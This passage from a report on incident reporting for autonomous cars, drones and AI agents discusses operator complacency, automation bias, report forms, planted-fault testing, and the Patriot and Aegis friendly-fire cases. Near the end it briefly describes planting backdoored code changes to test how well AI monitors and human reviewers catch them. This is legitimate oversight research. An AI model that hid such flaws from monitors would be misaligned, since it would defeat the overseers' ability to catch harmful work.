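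A scheme can instead collect reports of anything that surprised the operator, or of every takeover. Surprise is a good trigger because it shows a mismatch between how the operator understood the machine and how it behaved, and a designer can learn from that whether the understanding or the behaviour was at fault. Takeovers are a good trigger because the software records them, so the people running the scheme can count how many went unreported. Either trigger would have covered the incident in which the car pulled out on the cyclist.

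Takeovers can be too frequent for operators to write a report on each one. Suppose each of the three evening supervisors at the robotaxi company imagined earlier takes over 40 times a shift. At five minutes a report, one evening's reports would take them ten hours in total. They won't do it, and if the company insists, some may hesitate to take over because they would then have to fill in a form. It would be better to give them a button that marks the moment, and to ask for a written account only when the car did something they had not expected.

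However, operators become less surprised by behavior they see often. A supervisor in their first week may report that the cars brake for shadows under a bridge, but one who has watched it happen for six months no longer thinks of it as an event. Operators also can't be surprised by a failure they never notice.

A reporting scheme can pick shifts at random and ask operators to describe each one, even if nothing went wrong. The descriptions might reveal workarounds, confusing screens and small oddities that operators no longer think to mention. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. A supervisor describing an ordinary evening before then might have mentioned a car hesitating at a single dark signal, though it is not known whether any supervisor saw this happen.

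Sampling takes paid time, produces mostly dull accounts, and is poor at finding rare faults. The three supervisors work about 90 shifts a month between them. If the scheme samples six of those shifts, and a fault shows up in one shift out of 50, the monthly chance of catching it is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent. Over a year the chance rises to about 77 percent, provided the supervisors notice the fault and mention it. None of the aviation schemes described above samples shifts in this way, so the case for it still rests on reasoning rather than experience.

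Surprise is probably the best main trigger for reports on autonomous systems, supplemented by a button for marking takeovers and a small random sample to show what has become normal. Near misses need no separate rule, because a near miss that the operator notices is nearly always a surprise. The company can keep reporting crashes as the law requires, but the scheme should also accept an operator's account of what led up to a crash, after explaining which protections apply.

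### The ASRS drone form

NASA lists eleven kinds of event that drone operators can report, including near collisions, lost radio links, drones that fly away, uncontrolled descents, miscommunication, and faults in "hardware / software / automation". Most of these involve harm or near harm, but a software fault could simply surprise the operator.

NASA invites reports of injuries but tells people not to report accidents, and its guide doesn't explain how severe an injury must be for the event to count as an accident. People could therefore report an accident by mistake, and accident reports are not confidential. A scheme should print its definition of an accident at the top of the form.

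The form has three parts:

- *Identity strip*: the contact details that NASA later mails back. NASA suggests checking that they are adequate, since an analyst with a question has no other way to reach the reporter.
- *Event and operational information*: background such as the weather, the location and the drone's equipment. Reporters can leave a question blank if it doesn't apply.
- *Narrative*: the reporter's own account of who was involved, what happened, where and when, why they think it happened, and how to prevent it. NASA also asks for relevant technical details, such as the radio frequency and the date of the last software update.

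NASA adds twelve questions that reporters can use to check their work. One covers the locations of both the pilot and the drone, which may be far apart. Others cover the light, the type of airspace, the pilot's part in the event, the contributing factors, the result and any ideas for correcting the problem. NASA also shows examples of a report with too little information and an excellent one, which any scheme could easily do too.

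These questions would work well for a drone flown by hand, but they leave gaps for one flying itself. None of the twelve covers what the pilot had told the drone to do, what they expected it to do next, or what the controller was showing. Some pilots volunteer all this in the narrative, but the people who most need prompting are those who don't realise that it matters. There is also no question about where the flight log is. The date of the last update is a weak substitute for a version number, since a pilot who updated yesterday may have skipped the previous release.

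### Asking pilots in pairs

With a form, the scheme hears only about events that an operator has decided to write up. In Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, in *Identification of Human Factors in Unmanned Aviation via Pilot Incident Reports*, the researchers tried asking pilots directly, because few drone pilots were then reporting to ASRS. They adapted a technique from wartime research on cockpit errors. They met two drone pilots at a time, promised to keep their identities confidential, and asked each pair to recall events of two kinds that had happened while they were flying:

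1. A hazardous situation or an error, whether it concerned the design, the procedures, communication or something else.
2. A hazardous situation or an error that someone spotted and put right.

By the time of the presentation they had collected about 40 incidents.

In one incident, a crew sent an aircraft to a practice area with high ground around it. The aircraft descended behind the terrain and lost its radio link, so it began its lost-link procedure, a stored plan for flying to a chosen place without help. That place was on the far side of the mountains, and the aircraft turned straight towards them. Luckily, it passed a gap where the link came back, and the crew sent it a better plan. Because the aircraft had followed its crew's instructions, a search of the logs for malfunctions might have found only a brief loss of signal.

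Another pilot described a red emergency button that switched off the system keeping the aircraft stable. Crews pressed it on the ground before every flight so that a moving control surface could not hit the people removing the wheel chocks. During one flight, the pilot reached for the landing gear and pressed the button out of habit. The aircraft banked 20 degrees and dropped its nose before the pilot recovered it, and crews now switch the system off from the keyboard. Until then, pressing the button had been routine, so an operator would have had no reason to report it, but a question about an ordinary shift could have brought it up.

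One pilot reported no incident, but when a colleague moved the aircraft's camera during a landing, the picture made the aircraft appear to be turning. The pilot had to concentrate to avoid correcting a turn that wasn't happening.

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that drone pilots are willing to share their experience, although the pilots who took part had presumably already agreed to talk. Their second prompt deserves copying, because people enjoy describing a problem they solved, and the answer shows a designer which cue revealed it. Talking in pairs may jog pilots' memories, but it may also stop them admitting mistakes in front of a colleague. The method takes far more of a researcher's time than a form does. Because vivid events are easier to remember than dull ones, the 40 incidents cannot show how often anything happens. The method would suit a new scheme best in its first weeks. A dozen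 such conversations would show designers which words operators use for what their machines do, so the form could use the same words.

### What a useful account contains

A drone pilot lost a DJI Mini 5 near the Angel of the North, a large metal sculpture in north-east England. In a three-sentence account printed in CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 15* (2026), the pilot reported that the drone had a transmission malfunction and probably landed somewhere when the battery ran down, and that its last known coordinates mark only where the signal failed. The drone's log recorded many measurements at millisecond intervals, and its last line showed that the drone was no longer connected to its controller. After examining the log, the manufacturer told the pilot it could not say whether the pilot or the aircraft was to blame.

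CHIRP's board could only guess at the cause. The sculpture's metal wings might have blocked the signal, the product was new and might have had a fault, or the drone might have taken off before fixing its position by satellite, in which case it might not have had a home position to return to. The board could have narrowed these down if it had known where the pilot was standing, whether the controller had shown a satellite fix before take-off, and what the pilot had set the drone to do if it lost contact. The log might contain the last two, but the pilot would have to supply their own position relative to the wings.

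A shorter report in the same edition is more useful. During a pre-programmed flight at 100 metres, a drone went behind a row of tall trees that the pilot had thought were low enough to keep it in view. That is the whole report, but it includes what the pilot expected, so CHIRP could give specific advice: pilots can fly a complicated route by hand before automating it, or pause the mission and move to where they can see the drone. CHIRP also warned that controllers often show height above the take-off point rather than above the ground below the drone. The report would have been useful to a designer too if the pilot had added how long the drone was out of sight and whether they thought of pausing it.

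The pilot who forgot a drone during a firework display also reported thinking that switching off the controller would make it come home. CHIRP's board suggested that the drone's lost-signal setting might have been "hover", so it stayed in place until its battery ran low and then landed there. A form should ask for both the setting and the pilot's expectation, since the mismatch between them is probably what went wrong.

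Asking only what the operator did can produce an honest but misleading answer. In March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca, a 39-kilogram delivery-type drone, was making repeated flights between a farm and a field beside a hospital in Coventry. One pilot controlled it from a distant office, and a safety pilot waited at the hospital with a second controller that could arm or disarm the motors. On the sixth flight the motors stopped in mid-air, and the drone fell 60 metres into a wood that was open to the public. All three people with controllers reported that they had not selected anything before the motors stopped.

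In an account reprinted by CHIRP, investigators found that a safety pilot's switch was set to "disarm" when the drone came within range. It had most likely stayed there since the previous landing. Because of a software bug, the drone obeyed the switch in flight, cut its own motors and disabled its parachute. If a form had asked the safety pilot what they did, they could probably only have answered "nothing". Asking what position they believed the switch was in, and when they last checked it, might have pointed the investigators towards the cause.

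Operators also tend to blame themselves. The pilot who lost a drone among branches in a gorge listed "over-reliance on obstacle avoidance capability" as a contributing factor, and CHIRP published the report under a heading that began "Pilot Error". That judgement may be fair, but it takes the place of facts a designer would need, such as whether the pilot knew that the sensors could miss thin branches, and whether the drone had stopped for other branches that day. Asking about fault prompts operators to blame or defend themselves, so a form is better without that question.

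### A model form

The form below collects the information those reports left out. In its invented example, a remote assistant helps a robotaxi around a parked van, and the car stops on a tram line. The assistant's name and contact details go on a separate strip.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What was your job, and what were you supervising? | Remote assistant. I answer whichever car asks for help. I had one request open and another waiting. |
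| 2. When and where did it happen? (We make this vaguer before publishing.) | Thursday 12 November 2026, about 7.20 pm by the console clock. Tram crossing on Harbor Street, northbound. |
| 3. Which software version was running, and had anything changed recently? | 8.3.1, from the bottom of my screen. The cars got it on Tuesday. |
| 4. What had you asked or allowed the system to do? Include any settings that mattered. | The car asked if a parked van was blocking its lane. I said yes and approved the path it drew around the van. |
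| 5. What did you expect it to do next, and why? | Wait before the tracks until there was room on the other side. It always did that on 8.2. |
| 6. What happened, in order? | It went round the van, joined a queue and stopped with its back half on the tracks. It stood there for about 50 seconds. No tram came. |
| 7. What did the screen or alarms tell you, and what did you notice in some other way? | "Waiting for traffic", in green. No alarm. The map doesn't show tram tracks. I saw them on the rear camera. |
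| 8. What did you do, and when? "Nothing" is a useful answer. | I opened the other request and came back after perhaps 30 seconds. Then I told the car to pull forward into a bus stop, and it did. |
| 9. Have you seen this before, and what could have made it worse? | Once, on Wednesday, at the same crossing. I didn't report it. Trams come about every eight minutes. |
| 10. Which logs cover it, who holds them and when will they be deleted? | Car 0417 and my console, 7.17 to 7.24 pm. The company keeps video for 30 days. |

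Nobody asked the assistant who was at fault, but the answers include the assistant's half-minute of inattention, the missing tracks on the map and the change of software, all of which an analyst can pursue. The question about expectations comes before the one about events because people find it hard to remember what they expected once they have described what happened. For the same reason, operators should fill in the form before watching any recording.

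A drone scheme could keep nearly all the wording and add the lost-signal setting to question 4. It should let people leave answers blank, as NASA and CHIRP do, though the analyst will want to call anyone who skips question 5.

Question 10 is the urgent one. California requires companies to keep sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision for three years, but that rule doesn't apply here because the car hit nothing. Thirty seconds would also have been too short. The car had been standing on the tracks for longer than that when the assistant moved it, and the approval in question 4 came even earlier. The log window should start before the operator's last instruction. The scheme should ask the company to save the recording on the day the report arrives, and the request should be broad enough that it doesn't identify one assistant.

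## Failures that operators do not notice

The remote assistant in the model form noticed the tram tracks only on the rear camera. If the assistant had spent another minute on the other request, the queue might have moved, the car would have driven clear of the tracks, and nobody would have written a report.

When supervisors miss a fault, the scheme receives no report, just as it would if every car had behaved well. Missed faults also tend to make a machine's improvement look larger than it is, because people check a machine less as it improves. Suppose a fleet has 40 faults a month and its supervisors notice and report half of them, which makes 20 reports. A software update halves the faults to 20, but the supervisors relax and now notice only a quarter, so the scheme receives five reports. Reports have fallen by 75 percent, although faults have fallen by only 50 percent.

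This loss of attention is *automation complacency* when people check a system less than its actual reliability warrants. It overlaps with *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of other available evidence. Automation bias leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the machine's suggestion despite contradictory evidence.

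Complacency and omission errors keep operators from writing reports, while commission errors can make the reports they do write inaccurate. For example, an assistant might approve a path around a van because the screen labelled it "parked", even though the camera showed a driver at the wheel waiting to pull out. If the assistant later writes that the van was parked, an analyst will take the machine's mistake for an eyewitness account.

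### Monitoring alongside other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple desktop simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to detect any that the routine missed. For some people the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

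People detected about 33 percent of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant, and about 82 percent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant group included people whose automation was always poor, so the constancy of the reliability seems to have mattered as well as its level. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

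Few operators have monitoring as their only task. The assistant with the tram, for example, had a second request waiting. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported to ASRS between 1986 and 1992. The most common lapse of awareness was failing to monitor available information, and the most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason. The analysis could include only lapses that somebody eventually discovered and reported.

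### Working with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared people with and without automation on the same events. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons when gauges went into the red, and pressed other buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map.

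Half of the participants had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for participants without it. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. People who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

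Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Participants with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. Based on these totals, an employer would be right to keep the aid. But a reporting scheme depends on people noticing the failures that the automation misses, and the aid made people perform much worse on those events.

### What practice and instruction failed to cure

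Parasuraman and Manzey brought this research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. When several tasks compete, people move their attention away from the task a machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they do not learn to move it back. They may even look at the right display without taking in what it shows.

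According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

Skitka's second experiment tested several obvious remedies with 144 students on the same kind of simulator. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The researchers told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they had to, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

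Neither a second person, nor the word "Verify", nor the order to check affected either kind of error. People who were taught about the errors followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The teaching had no effect on how many unannounced events people missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six across participants. This would make sense if attention is the problem, because a sceptical person can question a wrong instruction but gets no cue to look for an event that the aid never mentions.

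Printing "stay vigilant" in a reporting scheme's newsletter will therefore probably do little. Putting a second supervisor in the room may not help much either, although the second students in this experiment also had multiplication problems to solve.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers used the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Nobody can watch several things at once, so even an ideal monitor, who divided their time according to how often each thing goes wrong and how serious it would be to miss it, would miss some failures. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if the operator checked less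 often than the ideal monitor would have.

Suppose a supervisor watches six cars, and the best possible pattern is to look at each one for ten seconds every minute. One car drifts out of its lane for five seconds and then corrects itself. The supervisor will see some of the drift only if it starts during the ten-second look or in the five seconds before it, so it must start within a particular 15 seconds of each minute. Even a supervisor who follows this pattern perfectly misses three drifts out of four. A careless supervisor who looks at that car for ten seconds every five minutes misses 19 out of 20. After one missed drift, or even three, nobody could tell the two supervisors apart without a record of where each had been looking.

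In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the ideal pattern of looking in a flight simulation and applied it to data from an earlier experiment. The ideal was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation fell further short of it, as the complacency account predicts. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson judged inconsistent with complacency.

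Parasuraman and Manzey replied that later experiments had measured checking directly. Researchers recorded which readings people opened before accepting an aid's diagnosis, and found that people opened too few to verify it. Skitka's first experiment also supports the reply. The students without an aid missed only 3 percent of the six events, so the events were not hard to see. But this doesn't prove the students with an aid were careless, since it is reasonable to look less often at something a good aid is also monitoring.

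Moray and Inagaki are right that a scheme should never conclude from one missed failure that the operator was complacent. The experiments are still good evidence that people, on average, notice fewer failures when they work with steady automation. Whoever is at fault, operators can't report failures they didn't notice, and the scheme can do more about a display that hides failures than about a person's character.

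The label can also distort research that uses the reports. In *An Exploratory Study of Automation Errors in Part 91 Operations*, Taylor, Keller and colleagues (2020) searched ASRS for reports from 2007 to 2018 that contained the word "automation" and came from Part 91 flying, which includes private and training flights. They attributed 73 of the 161 reports they found to pilots' dependence on automation and 34 to malfunctions. They took this to suggest that complacency causes more trouble than malfunctions do.

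The counts support that only weakly, because pilots can't report a malfunction they never noticed, and some may call themselves complacent when a display misled them. In one report from the dependence group, the pilot wrote, "I was unable to determine what had gone wrong", which could just as well describe a badly designed system.

### Supervising a coding agent

Most of these experiments used simulators from the 1990s. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and noted that research on automation bias in workplaces with modern AI is still limited. A recent experiment more closely resembles the work of today's operators.

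In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that automatic checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they missed. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee a correct program. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, change it or question the agent.

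Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. Someone that confident would see nothing to report, and would honestly answer no if asked whether anything had gone wrong.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program was meant to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and did not realise what it meant.

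Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which fits the earlier finding that practice alone does not eliminate complacency.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. Neither the gaze and heart measures nor the amount of typing or cursor movement reliably showed whether someone would catch a defect. The time spent on a task did, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent more of that time not typing. An employer who judged supervisors' attention by how busy their consoles looked could easily mistake the less attentive supervisors for the more attentive ones.

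The programs were short and the stakes were low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered, so the results may exaggerate how much people miss in serious work. But participants had only one function at a time to review, and people who delegate larger jobs to an agent have far more to read.

### Asking operators after the log shows an anomaly

Software can find some of the failures that operators miss by searching logs for events such as a hard stop, an unexpected change of mode or a long pause in a live lane. It can then prompt the operator to describe what they remember. For the car on the tracks, the console might display this question at the end of the shift: "What do you remember about helping the car on Harbor Street at about 7.20 pm?" As with the form, the operator should answer before seeing any recording.

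The most useful answer may be "I didn't notice anything", because the designer can learn from it that nothing on the screen drew the assistant's attention to the stopped car. Operators will give that answer only if it is as easy to give as any other and has no consequences for them.

None of the experiments above tested a prompt sent after the event, so the evidence for this remedy is indirect. The word "Verify" had no effect in Skitka's experiment, but it appeared beside every instruction, whether the instruction was right or wrong. Specific signals seem to work better. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified a defect when a failed check came with a comment about it. In the five cases where people misread the evidence, a question about that specific output might have been enough for them to notice the failure.

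Prompts take little time to answer. At the imaginary robotaxi company, the three evening supervisors work roughly 90 shifts a month between them, so two prompts a shift, at two minutes each, would take them about six hours in total. Sending many more would defeat the purpose, because operators could stop paying close attention to the questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests from an AI agent stop paying close attention to what they approve.

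People who receive a prompt can also infer that something happened, which may lead them to remember more than they saw. The scheme can reduce this effect by sending some prompts about ordinary moments, so that people cannot tell from a prompt alone whether something happened.

Confidentiality needs more care, because the company's software has a record of whom it prompted. The answers should go straight to the scheme, not through the company. Before publishing an account, the editor should still check how many people received a similar prompt that month.

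The log can flag only the anomalies that someone has programmed it to detect. It would not have flagged the missing refunds, because every automatic check had passed.

### Letting operators meet failures in training

Operators who have seen a system fail may watch it more closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment suggests this, because people caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied. In a later experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, people who encountered rare failures of an aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

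The coding experiment suggests that the benefit of seeing a visible failure can be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and across all tasks, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one (39 and 40 percent). Such rapid fading is plausible but needs a larger test.

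Showing people the defects they missed may have a longer-lasting effect. After the first round, the researchers told participants how their three programs had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in that round to 51 percent in the second. They did not check more often, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Some of the improvement could be ordinary learning, and one participant admitted to suspecting a trap. Participants' confidence barely changed, so even after seeing their own mistakes, they were poor judges of whether they had made another.

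This favours short training sessions repeated through the year over one long course at the start. Each session should include failures that the display doesn't announce and should end by showing operators what they missed. An hour every three months for 24 supervisors takes 96 hours of staff time a year, plus the cost of the simulator and a scenario writer.

Training may also teach supervisors too much distrust. A supervisor who has spent an hour watching cars fail may take over from a car that is handling a junction well, which can also cause an accident. In Skitka's first experiment, people who ignored the aid altogether would probably have done worse. Scenarios should therefore include plenty of correct behaviour, and trainers should count needless interventions as well as missed faults.

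### Planting known faults in simulation

The same sessions can measure how much operators notice. Trainers plant a known number of faults at known times, then count how many the operators respond to or mention afterwards. Without this measurement, the people running a reporting scheme have only the reports they receive and cannot tell what share of failures anyone noticed. Working out how many reports are missing takes further steps, because some operators notice a failure but do not report it.

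Noticing a fault should be scored separately from fixing it, which is a stricter test. Skitka counted any response to an event, right or wrong, as a sign that the person had noticed it. Dissanayake and colleagues found four cases in which people recognised a silent defect but failed to repair it, though they could still have written a useful report.

Sessions also need to be long and fairly dull. In the 1993 experiment, the two groups' performance took about 20 minutes to diverge, so a ten-minute exercise with a fault in it would mostly measure how people behave when they are fresh. Even a long session will probably overstate how often operators notice faults, because they know they are in a simulator and may expect a test.

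The result depends heavily on which faults the trainers choose. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75 percent of the planted defects in the billing program but only 8 percent of those in another. A single average over such different faults means little, but a designer can use a separate rate for each kind to see which failures the display hides. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that tests with planted errors do not measure how well people detect kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

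Investigations and logs are a better source of faults for training than earlier reports, which include only faults that somebody noticed. For example, a simulator could start a flight with the safety pilot's switch set to "disarm", as in the Coventry crash, and record whether the pilot looks at the switch.

Small samples limit the conclusions that a scheme can support. If 24 supervisors each face two planted faults and notice 29 of the 48, the detection rate is 60 percent, but with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. It would take several rounds of planted faults to show whether a new display had helped.

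A company can plant faults in the real work of AI agents, provided that someone removes them before they do harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among their agents' work and measure the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. It found that, as of November 2026, nobody had run or publicly shared a comparable test of the human reviewers. For cars and drones, planted faults should stay in the simulator.

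Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to missed faults with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers can reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure people are judged by soon stops measuring what it should. Supervisors who feared for their jobs would learn to spot the planted faults and tell each other about them. The scheme would be safer if it kept individual results itself, showed them only to the person concerned, and gave the company the rate for each kind of fault.

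## Failures that operators notice but do not report

Planted faults can show whether supervisors notice a failure, but not whether they would report a real one. For example, a remote assistant might be watching through a robotaxi's front camera as the car waits at a junction. A cyclist approaches from the left, but the car's map of nearby objects shows nothing there, and the car pulls out. The cyclist brakes hard, then rides on. The assistant has seen the car miss a cyclist, which a designer would want to know, but may leave it out of a report or not write one.

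One possible reason is *deference in reporting*, which means leaving out or softening an observation because the operator presumes that the machine, its maker or a superior knows better. The assistant could defer in several ways:

- *To the machine*: the car has radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, so it must have seen something the assistant did not.
- *To its maker or a superior*: the assistant is sure about the cyclist, but assumes that the engineers allowed for gaps like this, or that the shift manager would have mentioned it if it mattered.
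- *To the log*: the assistant remembers the cyclist braking, then reads that the car recorded no object in its path, and drops the cyclist from the account.

Some assistants don't report a failure because they fear punishment. They believe what they saw but don't want anyone to connect them with it. Others don't know where to report, though they may talk openly about the failure with colleagues. Immunity helps the first group and a poster with the reporting address helps the second, but neither will persuade an assistant who thinks they were mistaken to report it.

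| What is holding the assistant back | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "A cyclist came from the left and had to brake hard. The car's map never showed the cyclist." |
| Deference to the machine | "I thought I saw a cyclist, but the car had a clear view, so it was probably a shadow." |
| Deference to the maker or a superior | "The car pulled out a bit close to a cyclist. I'm sure the engineers know about this." |
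| Deference to the log | "The car pulled out at 8.14 pm with no object in its path." |
| Fear of punishment | "The car pulled out normally. I was watching the screen throughout." |
| Not knowing where to report | Nothing, though two colleagues hear about it |

An analyst who reads "probably a shadow" or "I'm sure the engineers know" has good reason to call the reporter, but the sentence copied from the log looks like the most precise account in the table and gives the analyst no such reason.

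People in authority can also give a record too much weight. Faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The software was not AI, but people trusted its output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. An operator who knows of such a case might well decide that contradicting a log is pointless.

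Operators are often sensible to defer to the system, since a laser sensor measures distance better than a person looking at a video feed. A reporting scheme should have operators write down what they saw, along with any doubts, so that someone else can check it, rather than try to convince them that they are right.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army trained its Patriot units to trust the machine. The Patriot is a missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its software classifies the objects its radar detects. A person must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

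American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to the soldiers who operate it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

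The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shooting. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The criteria were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have. On 22 March the Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait on a flight path that met these criteria. Its IFF didn't answer because of a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

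The crew had little other information. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its path was about to change. According to the board, they had about one minute to decide, which might have been long enough to question the classification over the radio, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds, which would have been too short.

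After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

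The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising generic threats, but not spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled the firing had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

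Everyday experience would have supported their trust. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 flights, so most crews would never have seen the software make a fatal mistake. But a crew deciding whether to fire needed to know how often engagements were against friendly aircraft, which was two of 11, or 18 percent.

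### What the Army already knew

Both main weaknesses were known before the war. Training exercises had repeatedly shown that the IFF equipment performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot's software misclassifying what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the findings were not added to crews' training or written procedures.

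After the 1991 Gulf War, stories circulated of Patriots in automatic mode nearly shooting down friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on that mode and raised them with the people developing the system and its training, but "got nowhere". Twelve years later, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

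Hawley's two accounts suggest several reasons why practice didn't change. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had convinced the Army that it worked. The units that used it went along with the developers' lack of urgency about misclassification, which looks like a whole branch of the Army deferring to the maker. When tests exposed problems with crew performance, evaluators tended to label them training issues and leave them for later, and most were never fixed. The Army's test rules also treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the weapon's performance.

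Developers also assumed that crews would compensate for the software's known errors, but nobody tested this, and trainers were teaching the crews to trust the software. A crew member who thought a track looked wrong would have had to doubt the software, the training and their commanders, without knowing that testers had already seen the same fault.

The reviews are good evidence of what the Army taught its crews to believe, but much weaker evidence about reporting, because they focus on why crews fired, not on whether anyone had noticed earlier errors and kept quiet. Still, the case suggests that a reporting scheme should tell operators about faults that other people have found. It also suggests that one disaster may not be enough to change an organisation. In a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, Hawley saw crews make similar mistakes, and the people who requested the software's release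 mostly ignored these mistakes.

### How the Navy used Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, which does a similar job from ships and has comparable automatic modes. The Navy taught its crews to be more sceptical. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that the IFF equipment might be faulty and advised them to get as many aircraft as possible to check an unidentified contact. If time was short and the contact had not given the correct reply, crews were to assume it was an enemy.

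Sailors who learn from an official manual that their equipment fails would plausibly find it easier to report a failure, because the report agrees with what they were taught. Kahn and colleagues did not test this, since they studied how the services used their weapons, not how many faults their crews reported.

Scepticism about a system can also mislead investigators. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. An investigator who relied on the crew's recollections would have blamed the system for an error it did not make.

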